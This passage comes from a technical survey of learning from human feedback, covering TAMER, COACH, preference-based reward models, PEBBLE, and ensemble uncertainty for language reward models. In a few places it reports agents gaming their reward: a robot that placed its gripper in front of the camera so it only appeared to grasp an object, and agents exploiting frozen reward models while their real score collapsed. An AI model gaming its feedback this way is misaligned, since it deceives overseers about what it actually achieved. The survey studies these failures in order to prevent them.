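Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes, and by the end it had passed the score of a professional game tester. People can therefore teach an agent to do something better than they can, provided they can recognise good results.

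Another nine people used the original TAMER with a linear model, and their agents learned no useful policy. Double DQN and A3C, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from the game's score, also failed to learn one in the same 15 minutes. According to Warnell and colleagues, several such algorithms had scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 even after days of training. Bowling is difficult for them because the score arrives long after the actions that determine it, whereas a human trainer can respond within seconds.

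The results come from a single game that suits this kind of feedback, since each roll has a clear outcome within a few seconds. Apart from the delay distribution, the researchers did not tune the settings, because collecting human feedback was too difficult. The comparison with TAMER changes several things at once, including the network, loss function and replay buffer, so it does not show how much the deep network contributed.

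### Feedback that depends on the policy

Both versions of TAMER treat a person's judgements as samples from a fixed function. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal while avoiding certain squares. The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well on its first two attempts, depending on the group, but every group saw the same acceptable route on the third.

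People rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third attempt got an average of +9.8 from those who had seen bad behaviour, −18.3 from those who had seen acceptable behaviour, and −10.8 from those who had seen good behaviour. On average, people therefore praised the same action only when it improved on what they had seen before.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function,

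$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total of future rewards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might choose. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

Suppose a robot can wait, take a slow route or take a direct route, and these are worth 0, 1 and 2. A trainer who gives feedback according to the advantage would respond as follows:

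| Recent behaviour | Average value | Feedback for slow route | Feedback for direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Takes the direct route 90% of the time and otherwise waits | 1.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

A method that treats feedback as a fixed reward and averages the signals for each action can choose the wrong action when praise fades. Early in training, it records +1 for the slow route and +2 for the direct one, and correctly prefers the direct route. As the robot improves, the trainer praises it less, and the next two signals for the direct route are +0.2 each. The average for that route falls to $(2+0.2+0.2)/3 = 0.8$, below the slow route's +1, so the robot switches to the slow route even though every signal for the direct route was positive.

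MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a real robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it then moved forward, because one reward was a weaker signal than the earlier rapid rewards and lowered its prediction for staying still.

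### COACH

Their alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), does not learn a model of the trainer's feedback. It uses each signal $f$ to change the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\theta$ contains the policy's weights and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Any positive signal makes the action more likely, however weak it is. Fading praise slows learning down but does not reverse it.

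This update has a theoretical justification. If $f$ were equal to $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the average update would follow the standard policy gradient, which points towards higher expected reward. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ does not change the average, because

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,V^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0 .$$

The policy's action probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Feedback that matches the advantage therefore leads the policy to a local optimum. In practice, people cannot see these probabilities and have to estimate the policy's usual behaviour by watching it.

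COACH handles reaction time by assigning each signal to what the agent was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of recent gradients in which older ones count for less:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Each signal then multiplies $e$ instead of a single gradient. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. For ordinary signals, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For a special reward of +4, $\lambda$ was 0.9999 and the credit took nearly 4 minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a long sequence of actions.

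Spreading credit this widely applies some feedback to actions it was not about. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) shows that this need not bias learning if people give advantage feedback, because the expected advantage of every later action is zero. Feedback on later actions therefore adds noise to earlier updates but cancels out on average. The paper uses this to prove that an episodic variant of COACH converges.

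With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that combined several skills. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the teaching strategies that COACH was designed for.

### Deep COACH

The original COACH experiments used hand-built image features and a linear policy. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Like Deep TAMER, their version uses a frozen encoder and a replay buffer. Each item in the buffer is a window of up to 10 steps that ends with a signal from the trainer.

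Replay causes a problem for COACH because old feedback refers to an old policy. Deep COACH multiplies each stored gradient by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If an action's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, its gradient counts a tenth as much. This reduces the influence of actions that the agent has mostly abandoned, but it does not update the stored feedback. In the route example, early praise for the slow route would stay in the buffer as +1, even though the trainer would now criticise it.

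Deep COACH also adds a strong bonus for keeping the action probabilities close to equal. A few pieces of feedback can then change which action is most probable, so the trainer quickly sees their effect. The agent departs from the theory by always taking the most probable action instead of sampling from the probabilities, because Arumugam and colleagues thought people would find random mixtures of actions hard to judge.

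They tested the method in the video game Minecraft, which they slowed down to give the trainers time to react. The agent had to walk to a gold block in one task and patrol the edge of a room in the other. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block but needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour began to change. On the patrol task it stopped frequently, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered.

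The trainers gave less feedback as the Deep COACH agent improved, as the advantage model predicts, although fatigue could have the same effect. Both trainers had co-written the paper, and there were only five trials of one task and three of the other. The results show that so little feedback from experts can be enough, but not that Deep COACH works better for ordinary users.

### Combining feedback with environment rewards

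An agent that learns only from people stops improving when they leave. If the environment provides even an occasional reward, the agent can use both. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, explored this idea with the original TAMER. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, developed a deep version with one network for each source. The first network, $\hat Q$, estimates long-term environment reward, and the second, $\hat H$, predicts human feedback as in Deep TAMER. The agent chooses

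$$a=\arg\max_a\big[\alpha_q\hat Q(s,a)+\alpha_h\hat H(s,a)\big].$$

Both coefficients start at 1, but $\alpha_h$ shrinks by 0.01% at every step and halves after about 6,900 steps. The trainer's feedback therefore guides early exploration, while the environment reward determines the final policy. This schedule is suitable only if the environment reward describes the task correctly. If people are giving feedback because nobody can write a good reward function, the schedule would phase out the more reliable signal.

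Arakawa and colleagues tested the method in a maze and a taxi game, using a program in place of the human trainer. The program praised moves that reduced the distance to the goal and criticised the others, but its feedback was sometimes late or missing. Adding the feedback directly to the environment reward helped when there was no delay, but with a delay it did no better than ignoring the feedback. When the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn.

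In a demonstration with a real person, a small robot car learned to get through a maze by treating a happy face as praise and several negative expressions as criticism. The software misread about 15% of expressions. If these errors are random, they reduce an average signal of +1 to $0.85-0.15=0.7$ without changing its sign. Systematic errors would be more harmful, for example if the person smiled whenever the robot made an amusing mistake.

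Simulated trainers are also more consistent than people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated recorded behaviour and often gave different ratings to attempts with similar scores. The simulated ratings did not vary in this way.

### Feedback from larger groups

Most early studies had fewer than ten trainers, often including the researchers themselves. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people with no training in the tasks or the algorithm. They rated the agent continuously as they watched, by moving a mouse over a scale rather than pressing buttons. GUIDE assumes a constant delay between the agent's behavior and the rating, and adds each rating to the environment reward. A second network learns to imitate the person's ratings so that training can continue after the person stops. With 10 minutes of feedback, the agents'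 success rates were up to 30% higher than with the same kind of reinforcement learning alone. The tasks were a version of Bowling and two maze games, one where the agent looks for treasure and one where it tries to catch an opponent.

The imitation network has the same weakness as TAMER if people's standards change. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the 50 people's ratings and found that very similar behaviour often got very different scores at different times. Shifting standards could explain this, but so could lapses of attention. To address the problem, they turn the ratings into comparisons within 5-second windows. Each window contains 10 ratings, which give 45 pairs. Two behaviours count as equally good if their ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale.

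In the route example, the feedback for the direct route is 1 point higher than for the slow route in both rows of the table, because the trainer subtracts the same average value from each route. Comparing ratings given close together therefore removes the effect of changing standards, provided the situations are also similar. These comparisons train a Bradley-Terry reward model.

For the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, the new reward models led to better agents than GUIDE's on all three tasks. Across all 50 people, the agents did slightly worse than GUIDE's on the treasure task. Ji and Chen then had all 50 people's reward models vote on each pair and trained a new model on the average votes. This gave the best results on all three tasks, and on the two maze games it beat a detailed reward function written by experts.

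Each reward model learned from 5 or 10 minutes of one person's feedback, so the models might disagree because people want different things or because some models have too little data. Their votes therefore do not measure epistemic uncertainty alone, even though they look like the output of an ensemble.

### Feedback for robots

In robotics, the evidence still comes mostly from small studies. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) screened 199 publications on robots that learn from human feedback and found 20 that measured effects on both the robot and the person. Ten of these were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants, and only one measured how safe people felt.

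Coroiu and colleagues also ran a virtual-reality experiment in which people gave feedback on how a robot moved around them. One group gave feedback when the system asked, and the other gave it whenever they wanted. Unprompted feedback better reflected how safe people felt. A system that chooses when to ask could therefore miss moments that matter to the person, even if its questions are informative for the model.

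Other recent systems let people show or tell the agent what to change instead of only approving or disapproving. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, in which the trainer picks from a few simple options to indicate how to improve an action. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026), 20 people could interrupt a simulated robot at any time and tell it in their own words what to do differently. The robot then retried that part of the task with the new advice. *BlenDAgger* (2026) tested physical corrections with 14 people who had little or no experience of controlling a robot arm.

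*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) applies the same idea to the reward itself, updating a robot arm's learned reward after each spoken or written correction. The method learned what users wanted by the end of a series of corrections, while competing methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. Participants watched a simulation for safety, because some competing methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers then used the participants' corrections to train a physical arm offline, so the live updates were not tested on the physical robot.

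## How does an agent learn from comparisons collected during training?

A trainer can watch an agent for minutes or perhaps hours, but many deep reinforcement learning agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by asking people to compare short video clips of the agent's behaviour. Their answers were used to train a reward model, which supplied the reward for everything the agent did. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience.

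### Three processes that run at once

The system consists of a policy and a reward model $\hat r$, and three processes run in parallel:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this behaviour and shows them to a person, who compares them.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons.

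The processes run asynchronously. Each answer can change the reward model, which changes the policy and therefore the clips that people see later.

Each clip lasts 1 to 2 seconds. The person can choose either clip, call it a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair. The paid contractors who gave most of the feedback took 3 to 5 seconds per pair. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happened and, because the two clips usually start from different states, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

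People judge whole clips, but the policy needs a reward at every step. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two if the reward of a clip is the sum of its steps' rewards. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is then

$$\hat P=\sigma\Big(\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)\Big),$$

where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$, and the raised number identifies the clip. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the answers, which for each comparison is

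$$-\mu\log\hat P-(1-\mu)\log(1-\hat P),$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and 0.5 for a tie. One answer doesn't show which moment of a clip mattered. The reward model has to work that out from many comparisons, by finding step rewards whose sums fit the answers.

The Bradley-Terry formula implies that the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two clips' totals grows. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability to $0.9\hat P+0.05$. Suppose the totals of two clips differ by 10 and the person picks the worse one. That answer adds 10 to the loss under the original formula but only $-\log 0.05\approx3$ with the adjustment, so one mistake has less influence on the reward model.

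The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a bootstrapped sample of the comparisons. The system rescales their outputs to a common range and uses the average as the policy's reward. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as people will judge and keeps those on which the three predictions have the highest variance. The method uses this variance only to choose pairs. It includes no pessimism, meaning that it doesn't lower the reward when the networks disagree.

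The timing of the questions is a compromise. The agent needs a usable reward early on, but the reward model also has to keep up with new behaviour. On Atari games, people first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy. After $T$ frames of training, the rate of questions was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T+5{,}000{,}000},$$

so it halved over the first 5 million frames. The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, which stopped the older ones from outweighing the new.

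Christiano and colleagues also removed clues about the goal. They blacked out the games' score displays and hid the end of each episode from the agent, because an episode that ends when a robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

### What the agents learned

The first tests used tasks with a known reward function, which the agent could not see. Knowing the reward function let the researchers measure performance and replace people with a scripted teacher, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward.

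On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. A human answer was usually between half as useful as a scripted one and just as useful, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, for which human answers worked better than scripted ones, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. With 1,400 scripted answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it assigned reward to behaviour that usually came before success. The human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the tasks.

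The results were weaker on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. With scripted answers, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on *BeamRider* and *Pong*. They never did on *Space Invaders* or *Breakout*, though they improved a lot on both. A set of human answers often worked about as well as a set of scripted answers 40% smaller. In *Q\*bert*, agents trained on human answers never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), published by DeepMind, goes further and lists *Q\*bert* and *Breakout* as games where the system failed to work at all.

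Human feedback clearly helped in the racing game *Enduro*. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so its score seldom rises. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score.

The more important test was behaviour for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips, but it produced a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an *Enduro* agent learned to stay level with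 other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves.

An agent trained this way learns what looks good to the person watching. OpenAI describes a robot that was meant to grasp an object but held its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The team fixed this by adding lines to the image to make depth easier to judge. Disagreement among reward models would not reliably reveal such a problem, because people can give consistent answers that are wrong.

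### What happened when the researchers removed parts of the system

Christiano and colleagues then removed or changed one component at a time, using scripted answers. The most striking failure came when they collected every comparison at the start of training. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

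Choosing questions by disagreement was less successful, and on some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation and say they would ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer.

The other tests varied the form of the feedback. On the robotics tasks, each answer was much less useful when people compared single moments instead of clips. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. Very short clips saved little time because people still needed a while to understand the situation. The team therefore used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

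Training the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons worked much worse for the robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where each reward was reduced to roughly its sign, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

### Why early comparisons stop being enough

The *Pong* failure follows from a change in the data. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $r$ be the true reward. The average squared error in the rewards that the policy receives is

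$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\big(\hat r(s)-r(s)\big)^2 .$$

Comparisons reduce the reward model's error in states that the policy visited when people gave their answers. Reinforcement learning then changes $\pi$, which changes $d_\pi$, and the new policy may spend most of its time in states where comparisons haven't reduced the error. Training also moves the policy towards states with high predicted rewards, including states whose rewards the model overestimates.

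A simplified version of *Pong* shows how this can happen even if the reward model fits every answer. Suppose losing a point is worth −1, continuing a rally 0 and scoring 1. An untrained agent misses nearly every ball, so the early clips show lost points and short rallies but almost no scoring. The reward model correctly learns −1 for losing and 0 for rallying. With no evidence about scoring, it might predict −0.2 for it, which would make rallying forever the best policy under that model.

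People can correct the error if they continue to answer questions. An agent that has learned to rally will sometimes score by accident, and a person who compares that clip with a rally will prefer the one where it scores. The predicted reward for scoring then rises, and the agent starts trying to score. However, incremental feedback can only correct errors about behaviour that the agent sometimes produces. If the agent never scored, more comparisons of its rallies would not correct the error.

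In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the reward model has to keep learning. They trained agents on nine games, using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them from a scripted teacher. They then froze the finished reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones on any game, even though the reward model had already learned from a whole run, including skilled play. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, they did far worse, and their predicted reward rose while their actual score collapsed.

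The original agents had trained alongside these reward models without getting stuck in this way. When an agent found a loophole, clips of it soon appeared among the questions, and the answers corrected the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in performance during joint training, but persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. A reward model can therefore work for the agent it trained with but fail for a new one, which may explore in a different order and find other errors. The correction also depends on the teacher recognising the loophole, which a person might miss, unlike a script with access to the true score.

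Ibarz and colleagues also found that choosing questions by disagreement did no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates. The same shift in behaviour may explain why it helped so little. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined a simple task in which an agent moves across a square to a goal. The clips with the most disagreement usually showed places the current policy no longer visited, so answers about them could improve the reward model overall without improving the rewards the agent was receiving.

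Hu and colleagues got better results by asking only about recent behaviour. In tests on simulated walking and running, drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history made learning worse. They also trained the policy more often on recent experience, where the reward model had the most relevant answers to learn from. High epistemic uncertainty therefore doesn't make a question worth asking unless the answer also matters for what the agent does next.

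### PEBBLE and the reuse of old experience

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from experience collected with the current policy and then discard that experience. These algorithms work well with a changing reward but need a lot of experience. Off-policy algorithms need less because they store experience in a replay buffer and reuse it. However, the stored rewards come from earlier versions of the reward model and may be wrong by the time the agent uses them.

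Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solved this problem by relabelling. Whenever the reward model changes, their system recalculates the predicted reward of every step in the buffer. Suppose the buffer contains 1,000 similar steps, and an old reward model gave 900 of them a reward of 1. After new comparisons, the model gives such steps −0.5, and the agent adds 100 more with that label. Without relabelling, the average reward is

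$$\frac{900\times1+100\times(-0.5)}{1000}=0.85,$$

so the agent goes on learning that this behaviour is good. With relabelling, all 1,000 steps have a reward of −0.5. No person has to judge anything again, because the system changes only the predictions. The human answers stay as they were, so relabelling cannot correct an answer that a person would now give differently.

PEBBLE's other main idea is to let the agent explore before anyone answers a question. An untrained agent mostly twitches, and a choice between two clips of twitching is hard to make and teaches the reward model little. During this pretraining, the agent gets a reward for reaching unusual states:

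$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert ,$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the buffer. A state at a distance of 2 from that neighbour earns 0.69, and one at a distance of 0.1 earns −2.3. This phase lasts only 10,000 steps and needs no human input, but it gives people a wider range of behaviour to compare.

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with their own version of the 2017 method, built on PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE needed 1,400 scripted answers to match its underlying algorithm trained on the true reward. The older method did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers. By that standard, PEBBLE needed at least a third less feedback. Adding PEBBLE's pretraining phase to the older method improved it on two of the three tasks.

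PEBBLE also matched learning from the true reward on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, but these tasks needed far more feedback. The largest feedback budget per task ranged from 2,500 comparisons for closing a drawer to 50,000 for the hardest tasks. At the contractors' pace of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, 50,000 would take a person about 42 to 69 hours.

On a four-legged walking task, relabelling improved performance significantly, and pretraining improved it further. Choosing questions by uncertainty also helped on this task and on most of the harder arm tasks, but made little difference on easier ones. PEBBLE's default rule picks the pairs whose predicted preference has the highest entropy, meaning it is closest to 50%. This rule suits a scripted teacher, whose answers contain no randomness, but with people it would also pick pairs on which opinion is evenly split.

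In a separate demonstration, the researchers acted as the teachers. They taught a simulated robot to backflip with 50 comparisons and another to wave a front leg with 200. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg, but with 200 human comparisons it learned to walk on both. These examples show that the method can work with human answers, but the paper does not systematically compare human and scripted teachers.

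### People, scripts and real robots

Most later work has also relied on scripted teachers, because testing algorithms with people is slow and expensive. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) made the scripts more realistic by simulating several kinds of human error. *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, criticizes many systems and benchmarks for still assuming an ideal teacher with access to the true reward, which is unavailable in the situations where people need this kind of learning.

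Replacing scripted answers with human ones can lower an agent's score slightly on average but substantially on particular tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score across seven simulated datasets of 78.6 with scripted answers and 75.5 with human ones. On one walking dataset, the score was 108.1 with scripted answers and 90.8 with human ones. The feedback was offline, so this test does not show how human errors build up when each answer affects the agent's later behaviour.

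Starting with a rough guess at the reward can reduce the number of comparisons an agent needs. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned correction $r'$ to a fixed prior reward $r^0$, giving $\hat r=r^0+r'$. The prior can be a simple formula, such as the negative distance from the robot's hand to an object, or code written by a language model. Comparisons train only $r'$. The method builds on PEBBLE but skips its exploration phase, because the prior already guides the agent's early behaviour.

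Cao and colleagues trained policies in simulation with scripted answers, then ran them on a physical robot arm. The table shows success rates at the last checkpoint they tested for each task.

| Task | Steps in simulation | PEBBLE | With a prior reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an object | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push an object | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up an object and carry it to a target | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

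The large gain on the hardest task is partly due to extra information, since PEBBLE received no prior. The prior also made learning less sensitive to wrong answers. In a simulated button-pressing task where the script answered 10% of questions wrongly, the success rate was 99% with a hand-written prior and 16% with a standard comparison-based method. With 15% wrong answers, the rates fell to 46% and 2%.

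Only one of these experiments involved real people. Five volunteers answered 400 questions about a simulated robot opening a window, and the method with a prior again learned faster than PEBBLE. However, the volunteers saw each clip's total reward as a rough guide, which made their task easier than it would be if nobody had written a reward function.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent result with both real people and real robots in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They argue that asking only which attempt is better is often ambiguous. For example, a robot might move toast to a plate with its fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. Their annotators watch two complete attempts, name in their own words the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better attempt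 for each quality. One reward model learns from all these answers, with the name of the quality as an extra input.

The policy learns to reproduce recorded attempts given their scores, and the researchers then give it high scores as input to get better behaviour. In the incremental version, the robot makes new attempts, people compare them, and the researchers retrain both models. On four real tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, the method's average result was 38 percentage points above that of the next best method, with 20 attempts per method. The toast task took 295 pairs of attempts, which produced more than 1,477 separate judgements. The advantage was less clear in one simulated task, where the success rate was 84%, against 79% for ordinary overall preferences with a matched number of comparisons, a difference within the margin of error.

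The annotators' criteria also changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first judged whether it made each fold, and later looked at wrinkles and alignment. New comparisons can therefore both correct the reward model's predictions about new behaviour and reveal preferences that people had no reason to express earlier.

Other researchers have focused on asking fewer questions. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) uses a pretrained model of images and text for most labels and asks a more reliable but costly teacher about selected uncertain cases. This cut annotation costs by 50% to 80% on several manipulation tasks, with similar or better performance. *DAPPER* (2025) trains a new policy from scratch after every update to the reward model, so that people see more varied behaviour. Its policies have also run on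 real legged robots. *UBP2* (2026) also uses uncertainty to guide exploration, and starts without recorded behaviour or a pretrained reward model.

Incremental feedback is harder to use on physical robots because early exploration can be dangerous. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) makes this point and adds that users have to stay involved throughout training. Cao and colleagues avoid the danger by training in simulation, while Torne and colleagues start from recorded demonstrations and collect feedback in rounds. *OHP-RL* (2026) keeps a person present during training on a real robot and treats each intervention as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot was about to take.

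## Which uncertainty methods work for language reward models?

The reward models for games and robots were mostly small networks that started from random weights. A reward model for language starts from a pretrained language model, because a few thousand comparisons are too few for a network to learn language from. Pretraining makes learning from human feedback far more efficient, but it also removes much of the variety among its members that an ensemble depends on.

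### From language model to reward model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, which produce a list of numbers for each token. Its last step turns the latest token's numbers into probabilities for the next one. To make a reward model, engineers replace that step with a scalar head, a small component that outputs a single number. The layers below it are the backbone, and the numbers they produce for the final token of a prompt and response are the embedding, $z$. In the simplest version that *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) describes, the head multiplies the embedding by a learned list of weights:

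$$r(x,y)=\theta^\top z(x,y).$$

The head is tiny compared with the backbone. *reward-lens* (2026) examines a Skywork reward model with about 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, so a linear head needs only about 4,096 weights. Engineers can use the comparisons to train both parts, or freeze the backbone and train only the head.

### An early test on summaries

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether an ensemble of reward models could choose useful comparisons for people to label. They copied a pretrained model, gave each copy a new random head, and fine-tuned every layer on comparisons between two summaries of the same Reddit post. Each copy also had its own version of the dataset, in which every comparison counted either twice or not at all. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each,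 would take a person more than four years of full-time work, so choosing better ones would have saved labor.

At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons from an existing dataset and revealed the human answer to one of them. The researchers tried three rules for choosing that comparison: picking the one with the prediction closest to 50%, picking the one with the largest variance between ensemble members, and Thompson sampling with a randomly chosen member. After 4,096 answers, no rule had done significantly better than choosing at random.

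The uncertainty estimates might have been poor, the rules might have used them badly, or the comparisons might all have been about equally informative. To test the estimates, Gleave and Irving replaced the human raters with a separate model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the true probability of every answer. They checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36, with 42 members, which explains only about 13% of the variation in error. The averaged probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, so a reward model can be right about as often as its probabilities imply even when disagreement between its members gives little indication of which predictions are wrong.

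Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, but they did not test this by varying the pretraining. They also studied only one task. They chose questions from existing pairs of summaries, which may have understated the benefit of asking better questions.

### What the members inherit

Ensemble members that share a backbone can all make the same error. For example, if the backbone represents fluent wrong answers much like fluent right ones, all the members may overrate the same wrong answer. Their disagreement does not reflect this error, and adding members does not remove it.

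Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times tends to produce similar models, because the weights usually stay close to their pretrained values. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists three sources of variation between the models: the new head's random weights, the order of the examples, and dropout.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, did vary the pretraining. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8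 points.

The models differed more when the researchers used one of them to pick the best of several responses. Reward models from the same pretraining run rated the picks more highly than models from other runs did, so some of the agreement within a run probably came from shared mistakes. Ensembles of five showed the same pattern. The table shows how often the summary chosen using the largest reward models beat one from the original policy.

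| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The judge was a still larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of their errors. Even so, the results support Gleave and Irving's explanation.

Few teams can afford to pretrain a large model five times. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) also found that ensembles of LoRA corrections give unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and it offers a cheaper remedy. It keeps the members' weights apart by adding a training term that favours a large nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For a matrix that stacks two members' weight vectors, each of length 1, the nuclear norm rises from 1.41 when the vectors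 are identical to 2 when they are perpendicular. However, networks with different weights can still make similar predictions. The strength of the term also partly determines how much the members disagree, regardless of the data.

### Rewards with no fixed zero

As noted earlier, comparisons determine only the gap between two rewards, so each head can have its own zero point, and even a different one for each prompt. Suppose two heads score the same pair of responses:

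| | First head | Second head | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Response B | 2 | −4 | −1 | 3 |
| Gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both heads give A a 73% chance of being preferred, so they agree about the comparison. An agent that estimated uncertainty for each response separately would still treat both rewards as almost unknown.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix this with an extra term in the training loss:

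$$\gamma\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2 ,$$

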